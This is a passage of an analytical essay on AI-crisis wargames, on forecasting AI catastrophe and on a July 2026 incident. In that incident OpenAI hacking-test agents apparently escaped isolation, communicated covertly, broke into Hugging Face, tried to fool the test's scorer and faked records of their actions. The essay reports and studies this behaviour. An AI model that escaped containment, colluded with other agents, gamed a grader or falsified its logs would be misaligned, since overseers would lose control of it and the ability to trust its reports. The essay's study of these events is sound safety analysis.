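The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in shutting down networks. If AI agents were responsible, mobilising could start a war with the country whose cooperation mattered most. Players were also reluctant to wait for certainty because they feared more attacks, and they said that not knowing who was responsible would push them towards aggressive action.

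They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power grids and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Smith and colleagues don't report how many players suspected each attacker. Suspecting China first would have been reasonable, since people have been behind almost all known cyberattacks. Leaving AI off the list would have been a worse mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official starts with 80 per cent on China, 15 on terrorists and 5 on a rogue AI. She then learns that the attack is also damaging Chinese power stations. She thinks the chance of that is 5 per cent if China is the attacker, 50 per cent if terrorists are and 80 per cent if a rogue AI is. Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting figure by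 the matching chance:

- China: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040
- Terrorists: 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075
- Rogue AI: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040

These become 26, 48 and 26 per cent when scaled to add up to 100. A colleague who agrees with her about everything else but has never thought of a rogue AI ends up 65 per cent sure that terrorists did it. Further evidence can't lead him to the right answer, because he has given it a probability of zero.

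The game was a poor test of whether officials would make this mistake. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the government considers shutting down digital systems "to contain AI agents", so the idea was there from the start. The series is also called "Day After AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do any mental task a person can.

Officials struggle to identify an attacker even when people are responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games RAND ran in which China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then moved on to physical attacks. Players could not decide who was responsible, or how to respond, quickly enough to be useful. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Emily Harding and Julia Dickson concluded from games about a deadly cyberattack that American policymakers have no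 coherent way of thinking about cyber conflict. The possibility of a rogue AI would give officials one more suspect to consider.

### The missing plans

In the second turn, set a week later, the government has confirmation that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

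Players in all four runs wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised telephone and internet networks, leaving the government without a safe way to coordinate. Two groups could not agree on what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others objected that people would smash equipment the country needed for its recovery.

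The players also found that the government lacked a plan for identifying infected machines, tracking them and shutting them down. They doubted that a wide shutdown was possible, since private companies own the machines and many come from abroad. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. They also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, which might require help from AI companies, where most of the expertise is.

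These findings, like the gap that Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise exposed, are better evidence than players' worries would be. But the players may not have known about every plan. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts, 15 of them junior, and an analyst at a research institute could easily be unaware of a secret plan. The fourth run is the most convincing because all 11 players had worked in government, and they too doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown.

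In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) agrees that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidents and gradually stronger countermeasures for systems that resist. Officials would need to know which kind of incident they faced to use this scheme, but RAND's players said they had no reliable way to find out.

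### A different wish list for each crisis

The plans players ask for depend heavily on the crisis they are given. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten games with 119 players about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The players' top priority was better outbreak surveillance. Girven describes another game, Two Moonshots, in which China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year while an American company claims to have it already. Its players wanted a credible way to check such claims, faster analysis of AI threats, and better ways of dealing with AI companies.

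Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, an invented AI model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so officials could no longer limit the attacks by putting pressure on one company.

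| Game | Crisis | Measures players or RAND's authors called for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | AI agents attack infrastructure | Fast analysis of AI systems, targeted shutdowns, backup systems |
| Viral Uplift | A virus designed with AI causes a pandemic | Early warning of outbreaks |
| Two Moonshots | Rival claims about reaching AGI | Technical checks on the claims, ways of working with AI companies |
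| European exercises | Criminals misuse an AI model | Agreed thresholds for a national crisis, independent tests of AI |
| Economic games | AI displaces workers | Monitoring of jobs, emergency spending powers, independent tests of AI |

The last row comes from RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games. A government that had played only one game might spend its whole budget on that crisis, for example on laboratories after the virus game or on switches after Robot Insurgency. To divide the money between them, it would need to know how likely each crisis is, and the games don't provide that information.

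Four of the five lists include a way for the government to examine AI systems itself instead of relying on the developer. A measure that helps in four different crises is a fairly safe choice. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because RAND designed or helped design all the games, used the same two-hour format and looked for missing capabilities each time.

None of the European exercises was about loss of control, but they help explain why officials might fail to act on a danger they believe is real. Players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

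A separate RAND synthesis covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026 on five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. It concerns a period in which legitimacy, the economy and "technical control might collapse" and collects players' views on what governments would need. Those views are useful for planning, but they don't show how likely the players thought a collapse was.

### Intelligence Rising

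RAND's players face a crisis that has already begun, whereas players of Intelligence Rising take part in the race that leads to one. The race is to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

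*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the games. A fourth author, who had not run any games, asked each facilitator to list lessons separately before they compared notes. But the three had been exchanging experiences for years and acknowledge that their views were not independent.

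Some of the lessons may reflect the rules, which made companies race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early. The paper reports that in most games the companies' progress outpaced the governments' ability to respond. That may well happen in reality, but a game built to produce it is poor evidence that it will. Other findings depend on who was playing. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and those who played the Chinese government tended to give priority to safe AI, which is better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of what China would do.

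In 43 games described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Their decisions look like a failure to act on a danger they accepted, but the rules also set conditions for winning, so some players may have taken risks in the game that they would never take in reality.

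The facilitators set AI progress in the game faster than they expected, partly so that players would consider the possibility. Real progress was closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts, yet they write that it is "often still difficult to accept the implications" of progress continuing at such a rate. ChatGPT's success surprised them, even though the game already included a boom in popular AI products.

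These three people had thought about rapid progress for years, described it to others and watched it happen, and it still felt unreal to them. They changed their plans anyway, and say they could reason their way to a new view of AI progress while their gut reactions lagged behind. An official may therefore not need to feel that a catastrophe is real before preparing for it. The three people's unease doesn't prove that they were resisting the truth, since rapid progress could still slow down.

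The facilitators believe that the game can greatly change what players think. In early turns, especially before ChatGPT was released, players worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. In later turns they worried more about catastrophe. The game would produce some of this shift by itself, because its AI systems become more powerful and dangerous each turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call these observations impressions and refer to a separate, then forthcoming study of the players by Mani and colleagues, based on surveys and interviews.

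### Red Horizon

*Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard University's Davis Center, describes an AI crisis that surprised the players at a 2018 exercise called Red Horizon. The exercise brings together up to 70 leaders from government, the armed forces and industry, who negotiate as the United States, China, Russia and NATO. During a quiet spell, the monitoring system in the American command room crashed. The players wondered whether the internet had failed, whether this was a cyberattack and whether China was making a move.

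After the crash, AI software took over the American side with the goal of winning. When the system restarted, the screen showed the paths of every American nuclear missile to targets in Russia and China, with a countdown of about 50 seconds. A specialist cancelled the launches by hand with about five seconds left. One player, Will Weinfield, said the players hadn't gone into the simulation thinking that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, was possible.

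Like RAND's players, the American team considered a human attacker, but uncertainty about the cause did not delay them for long, because stopping the launch was the right response whether the cause was China, a software fault or an AI. The players in Robot Insurgency had no response that would stop the crisis whatever its cause.

The surprise at Red Horizon is better evidence than anything in the RAND games that an AI crisis didn't come to mind, because the Red Horizon players had come to practise negotiation. But it is only one player's recollection, in an essay that ends by inviting readers to take part in the next exercise. The essay doesn't make clear whether the organisers had planned the takeover. In 2018 few people had any reason to expect AI software to seize a nuclear arsenal, so not thinking of it first was hardly a mistake.

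### "Don't fight the scenario"

Organisers of tabletop exercises commonly tell players not to "fight the scenario". Players must accept the events described, however unlikely they seem, and work on the response. Without this rule, a group could spend the whole session arguing about whether software can take over a factory and never find out that nobody has a plan for shutting one down. The rule also lets players speak more freely, since they can propose a response to rogue AI without implying that they believe in it.

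The rule makes disbelief almost impossible to see. If four of 12 players privately consider the scenario impossible but follow the rule, they will discuss data centres and back channels like everyone else, and the note-taker will record 12 people taking rogue AI seriously. Robot Insurgency has a similar effect without stating the rule, because its second turn presents the AI agents' guilt as confirmed.

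The game therefore shows what players would do if the crisis happened, which is only half of what a planner needs. If a shutdown plan would prevent $200 billion of damage in such a crisis, its expected benefit is

P(crisis) × $200 billion.

Planners who play the game in the same way could still disagree about funding the plan, because they may give the crisis different probabilities. A planner who gives it a 1 per cent chance should value the plan at up to $2 billion, while one who gives it a 0.001 per cent chance should value it at up to $2 million and would reject the budget request.

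Intelligence Rising gives players more freedom, and some of them resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this may have reflected a realistic view of markets or difficulty imagining something alien. They lean towards the second explanation, calling it a possible blind spot and citing the power of the East India Company in the eighteenth century. But one historical case doesn't show that the players were wrong, and nobody asked them what probability they gave the scenario or why.

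In RAND's economic games, by contrast, players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist government control. Intelligence Rising's games took place between 2020 and 2024 and RAND's between 2025 and 2026, so opinion may have changed as these companies grew. RAND's players had also just read a scenario about economic upheaval caused by AI, and people asked to work through a danger may stop disputing it.

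### How to measure what a game does

Scenario exercises can inflate people's probability estimates, as they did for Tetlock's political experts, so organisers need to ask players for probabilities to learn how a game affects their beliefs. Before the briefing, each player could privately estimate the chance of a defined event, such as AI agents causing 20 deaths before 2030, then estimate it again after the game and several months later. If estimates rose after the game but later fell back, the game had probably affected players' mood rather than their beliefs. A lasting rise would suggest that it had changed their beliefs, but not that the new estimates were more accurate.

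The before-and-after comparison also needs a control group, which the Harvard talk lacked. This group could spend two hours on a similar attack that turned out to be the work of criminals. If both groups raised their estimates of an AI attack equally, the AI part of the scenario would have made no difference.

Players in the same room influence one another, so an experiment needs more of them than it seems. If *m* people play each game, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from which game they attended, the number of independent answers is roughly the number of players divided by

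1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 12 people in a game and an invented *ρ* of 0.2, the divisor is 3.2, so Robot Insurgency's 50 players would count as about 16 independent ones. Girven reports more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 700 seats, or roughly 200 independent answers, so the series was large enough for a useful experiment. If RAND had assigned its games at random to two kinds of crisis, about 100 independent answers for each kind would usually have been enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is about how much closer people felt to a disaster after using the As-If Machine than after reading an expert's story.

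The same design could test whether officials fail to consider AI as a suspect. Every group would get the same first turn, with no mention of AI, and each player would list suspects with probabilities before anyone spoke. Later evidence would point to China in some games and to AI agents in others. Good judges would raise their probability for the right culprit in both versions. Suspecting AI in every game would be an error, as would never suspecting it.

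Different organisers should also run the games, because a single team can build the same assumptions into all of them. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player describes a Washington exercise based on AI 2027 and attended by well-known AI thinkers and former officials. In the game, an AI system openly went rogue, and governments unplugged its servers around the world. The shutdown took several months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players lost because they largely agreed at the end that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. A group of sceptics could have made the same moves and declared victory. Outside judges who read the record without knowing which group had played could show how much of the ending came from the moves and how much from the players' beliefs.

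Inviting company insiders creates a different bias. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprinted Axios report, senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately preparing for the public and political revolt that would follow an AI catastrophe. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. That forecast will be easy to check by late 2027. The insiders know the technology well, but the planning the article describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI said its own exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable.

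RAND plans to test the measures its players asked for. In later runs of Robot Insurgency, some players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may have better-protected infrastructure, and others may get a ready-made plan to criticise. If players with the new tools do no better, the tools may not be worth buying. These runs would have to keep everything else the same, because RAND made small changes to the scenario over the first four.

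The last step is the easiest to check outside the game. A year later, organisers could ask the agencies whether anyone had written the shutdown plan or opened the channel to China. They can also compare the games with the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, a real attack by AI agents.

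## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A little over a year after the first Robot Insurgency games, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and the other was a more capable research prototype that it did not plan to release. Hundreds of agents running on these models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data but had not altered any public models.

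Although the intrusion was nowhere near a catastrophe, it tested imagination and planning better than a game would, because people at both companies had to work out what was happening without a facilitator to tell them.

### Who noticed what

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flags a scan of its research network | Staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
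| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds an intruder's account with full control of a server that the agents use | It takes the server offline, closes the gaps it knows of and resumes hacking tests on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face finds an intrusion run by an AI agent | It stops the intrusion, tells law enforcement and announces the attack on 16 July, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the attack | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
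| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity in its own systems | Staff investigate and see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The two companies compare evidence and conclude that they are probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face recognised within days that an AI agent was attacking it, but did not know whose agent it was. In a post on 16 July, it said the agent might be using either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Either way, somebody would have intended the attack. Hugging Face did not list an AI company's own test as a possibility, much as the shortened fault trees left out the ignition.

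OpenAI had more evidence to work with. On 17 July it approached Hugging Face as a possible victim, although 12 days earlier its staff had found a compromised server and restricted what test agents could do with it. Whoever wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the server. OpenAI's first public statement, OpenAI (2026), credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That was true of the activity inside OpenAI, but finding the link to Hugging Face required a public announcement by the victim and a comparison of stolen credentials. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the event.

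### Earlier signs and hindsight

OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who investigated on 27 June also identified a message board. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or why it mattered.

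Hindsight bias makes it easy to judge these people too harshly. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the car experiments, demonstrated this in 1975. People who had learned how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who had not learned it, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. OpenAI also looked for warning signs after the event, in reviews that covered millions of training and test runs, and anyone who searches that much material knowing the outcome will find warnings.

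On 27 June, the on-call staff saw an agent scanning a network during a test of hacking, which looks a lot like an agent doing its job. They may well have been right that a break-in at another company was very unlikely. Whether they were right to let the test continue is a separate matter. If stopping costs *C* and a breach costs *L*, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is greater than

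C / L.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lost day of testing costs $50,000 and a breach costs $20 million. Stopping testing after an alert is then the better choice if more than one such alert in 400 comes before a breach. If only one in 10,000 does, stopping every time would cost far more than it saved. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which was the case.

The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that somebody or something had full control of one of its servers. Staff treated this as a software fault and closed the gaps they had found, but on 8 July the agents reached the internet through another one. The staff seem to have gone wrong at the second of the four steps to accepting a catastrophe. They saw a security gap in a server, when the larger problem was a group of agents that kept looking for gaps and told one another what they found.

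### What people had imagined

| Feature | Earlier scenario | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agents came from | AI 2027: unreleased systems at a leading AI company | An unreleased OpenAI prototype, along with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| First suspects | Robot Insurgency: China, terrorists or a rogue AI | An unknown attacker using an AI agent |
| What the agents were after | AI 2027: goals of their own, over several years | A pass on a hacking test |
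| Harm | Robot Insurgency: 26 deaths and national disruption | Stolen credentials and some internal data |
| Time until people knew the source | Robot Insurgency: one week | One week after the attack ended |

AI 2027 deserves some credit for the first row, since it placed the danger inside an AI company before any public release. The match in the last row is a coincidence, although someone could present it as evidence that RAND foresaw the incident. RAND set the second turn of its game a week after the first and had no way of knowing how long a real investigation would take.

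Vague scenarios are even easier to match to events. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". Five days later, it emerged that the attack came from a test at an AI company, and the description fitted just as well. A scenario that fits both a criminal's agents and a laboratory's runaway test gives planners little help in telling them apart.

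A correct prediction is evidence of good forecasting only if it could have been wrong. Suppose a sceptic about AI risk had given a 90 per cent chance that AI agents would break into some company by the end of 2026, and a worried forecaster had given 95 per cent. A break-in would then favour the worried forecaster by only 95 to 90. If they had instead given 1 and 5 per cent to the chance that hundreds of agents from separate tests would secretly join forces, that event would favour the worried forecaster by 5 to 1, provided someone had written the prediction down beforehand.

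Even a specialist who knew that the attack had happened misjudged it. Ajeya Cotra worked on the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists five things she had been "very wrong about". She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but the investigators found about 1,200 that had communicated without permission and 700 that had taken part in the attack. She had also thought the agents were stealing the answers to the test. They had already found a way to produce the answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained a faked command.

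The motive was already familiar from reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI had studied reward hacking for about a decade, but Cotra had not expected the scale, the cooperation or the effort to hide it.

She also writes that, compared with cases from six months before, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Nobody has a way to measure that distance, and a vivid case tends to make what remains feel short. Her other forecast is more useful because it has a date. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Outsiders may struggle to confirm this, since the presence would be hidden.

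### Which plans existed

According to Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, Hugging Face's detection system connected the scattered signs of the attack but did not raise the alert's priority, so nobody on call was notified. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that they reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the leading commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Nobody at Hugging Face had planned for this. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. RAND's players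 had expected to need AI companies' help in analysing an unfamiliar system, but had not expected the companies' products to refuse to help the victim.

SANS, which trains security staff, notes that most response plans assume a human attacker, who pauses between stages and tires of failing. These plans also had no provision for a crime that no person intended to commit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that after OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent.

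OpenAI had isolation, monitoring and on-call staff, but it ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its public products. When it later ran one of those safeguards on records of the incident, the safeguard flagged many of the dangerous actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American, in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and that OpenAI seemed to have added it only afterwards. The plan to stop the agents worked reasonably well once OpenAI used it. The company began shutting the tests down shortly after it investigated the alert of 19 July.

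### Was it "rogue AI"?

Headlines described the agents as having gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Scientific American because the agents were doing the task they had been given, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, accepted it in a limited sense, saying that the agents had no malicious aims of their own but went far beyond anything OpenAI intended.

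Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the word "rogue" suits OpenAI, because it makes the models look unstoppable and excuses the company for neglecting basic engineering. OpenAI's own account supports her argument. People chose to run the tests without the usual safeguards, to leave the agents a connection for installing software, to let a suspicious run continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July.

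But denying that the agents went rogue can mislead too. Haggstrom points out in *Going rogue* that the classic worry about AI is a machine that pursues the goal people gave it by ruinous means. Such a machine wouldn't count as rogue on Woodward's definition either, but that would comfort nobody. Haggstrom also describes academics who defended the claim that the whole affair was a publicity stunt by OpenAI. This is a rare recorded case of people disbelieving an AI incident after it had happened, though the source is an opponent's account of a few letters. Suspicion of a company's publicity is often sensible, but anyone who calls this a stunt has to explain why another company reported the attack to law enforcement five days before OpenAI said anything.

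The evidence published in late August weakens the claim that the agents simply did as they were told, since they worked to deceive the scorer, but it doesn't affect Khlaaf's case against the company. Careless people built the test, and the agents then acted against those people's wishes. OpenAI's main difficulty in controlling the agents was that it didn't know there was anything to stop.

The incident may have been less unusual than OpenAI suggests when it calls it an "outlier scenario". Haggstrom notes that Anthropic soon admitted to three cases in which one of its own models had hacked a third party during testing, the earliest in April 2026. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's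 staff could not have used Anthropic's cases in June, because Anthropic had not yet published them.

### Planning for the next one

OpenAI stopped all work on the prototype on 25 July. It later paused parts of its development of new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It has also tightened its test isolation, monitoring and incident response.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, by Curi (2026), published on 9 October, reports that AI companies are privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. The planners consider that agents could escape from an internal test, as in the July incident but on a larger scale, or that people could misuse models already on sale. They assume that Democrats, stronger after the November elections, would quickly try to shut AI down, but would then find that Congress does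 not understand the technology, that the economy depends on building data centres, and that anyone can already download capable models. A proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI has support from both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn every system off.

The planning Curi describes mostly concerns the politics of a disaster, and much less how to keep essential services such as water running. The companies do other safety work that her article leaves out. She also writes that many leading researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable. OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

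The insiders' forecast of a major event within six to 12 months may be right, but they made it less than three months after an attack that is very easy to recall. Some security specialists are unconvinced. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about agents taking over the internet, and that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the warning "far-fetched".

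Small incidents can help with such forecasts, but less than one might hope. If *n* incidents happen in a year and each has a chance *q* of becoming a disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose 44 incidents happen next year, the same number METR has documented so far. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 36 per cent. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 4 per cent. Nobody knows the true probability, *q*, and the record is little help in estimating it because no incident has yet become a disaster.

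### Public opinion before and after

Many Americans were already uneasy about AI before July. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That figure jumped from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 since. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. This rise is compatible with Pew's steady figure, because people can come to expect more harm from AI without changing whether they are more concerned than excited.

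Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30 per cent of Americans were angry about AI in August, the month after the intrusion, up from 19 per cent in late 2024. Half were worried, and 59 per cent wanted strict regulation.

The two measurements are about 20 months apart, so the rise in anger may not be due to the attack on Hugging Face. If anger had grown steadily, it would have risen by about half a point a month and reached at least 29 per cent by mid-July, before anyone outside the companies had heard of the attack. People also had other reasons to become angrier. In a survey by Gallup (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent.

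Two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by four points through sampling alone when the results are near 30 per cent, so a small effect of the incident would not show up. A large effect that faded within weeks would not show up either.

A poll that happened to be running on 21 July would be much better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered just before the news with similar people who answered just after, when little else had changed. If the poll also asked who had heard of the attack, they could check whether the change appeared only among those people, though people who follow such news may differ in other ways. Still, researchers could not tell from the poll whether people were too frightened or not frightened enough, because that depends on the same unknown *q*.

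## A proposal to separate inventing scenarios from estimating them

Nobody can yet say how often a small AI incident would grow into a disaster. Insurers have a similar problem with terrorism. They usually predict losses from past claims, but there have been too few large attacks to do that, so the US government regularly asks them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack.

In 2024 the Treasury told insurers to suppose that a car bomb had gone off at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, at the corner of Central Avenue SW and Upper Alabama Street in Atlanta, and that the wind had carried radioactive caesium from it about ten kilometres north-east. Each insurer had to estimate what it would owe for damaged buildings, lost business and employees' medical care.

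The 2025 question described an attack in Newark, New Jersey, from which insurers estimated they would lose $1.5 billion in total, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The 2026 question combined a physical attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a cyberattack that disrupted the cloud services running on them, and the estimated total was $14.6 billion. Damage to buildings and injuries to workers made up $1.6 billion of this, so insurers that considered only the physical attack would have missed almost nine-tenths of the losses. Both totals exclude small insurers and liability claims.

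The U.S. Treasury asked who would pay after each attack, but not how likely the attacks were. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking both questions about AI repeatedly, with one team writing catastrophe scenarios and another estimating them.

### From unimagined to observed

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined, which they label with the Latin for "God alone knows". Given enough time, every possible catastrophe would happen, but people would learn of each one by suffering it. The proposal aims to help people imagine more of them beforehand. It is a remedy for what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record.

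Each round of the process has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government department, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes one catastrophe in detail.
2. Underwriters, the people at insurance companies who assess risks, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for the kinds of event that really occur.
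4. The agency combines the figures into one estimate of the known risk, for decision-makers to use.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another catastrophe and starts again.

Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on New York subway trains carrying 5,000 people. They want each scenario to include at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster by acting differently, so that people can use it to make plans as well as estimates. In this one, a government could require AI companies to report requests like the terrorist's, and security agencies could then check laboratories and warn passengers.

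### The model

The total loss from catastrophes over *t* years is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes happen at random at a steady average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and one catastrophe doesn't make the next more or less likely. If ξ (xi) is the average loss per catastrophe, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ.

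Suppose that an agency has one kind of AI incident on record and has written two stories about others. All the numbers are invented.

| Event | Status | Rate per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into a company | Observed | 2 | $20 million | $40 million |
| AI agents disable several banks | Imagined | 1 in 50 | $2 billion | $40 million |
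| AI agents black out a region | Imagined | 1 in 200 | $30 billion | $150 million |

Carpenter and colleagues' estimator adds imagined events to observed ones and gives $230 million a year, compared with $40 million from observed events alone.

Few analysts are that blinkered, so the model includes a number π for each imagined risk, the share of it that an analyst would take into account without the exercise. (It has nothing to do with circles.) If our analyst has read about attacks on banks, her π might be 0.5 for the banks and 0.2 for the blackout. She would estimate 40 + 20 + 30, or $90 million. Her shortfall is the sum, over all the imagined risks, of

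(π − 1) × λ × ξ,

which is −0.5 × 40 − 0.8 × 150, or −$140 million.

The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. In this model the variance of the yearly loss from one kind of event is λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the loss from one event to another. If every blackout cost exactly $30 billion, σ would be zero and the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be about $2.1 billion, or 14 times the yearly average. An insurer that set aside $150 million a year would stay solvent for a long time, then go bankrupt when a blackout happened. The analyst who gives the blackout too little weight therefore underestimates both the average loss and the spread of possible losses.

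The model can't show that speculation makes estimates more accurate, because it measures the analyst's shortfall against the agency's own estimate. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the analyst can't estimate the imagined events better than the underwriters, and that the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero. Suppose instead that the underwriters' rate for the blackout is ten times too high, and the true rate is 1 in 2,000 years. The blackout's expected loss is then $15 million a year, and the true total for the three events is $95 million. The agency's estimate of $230 million is far too high, and the analyst who ignored most of the blackout happens to be almost exactly right.

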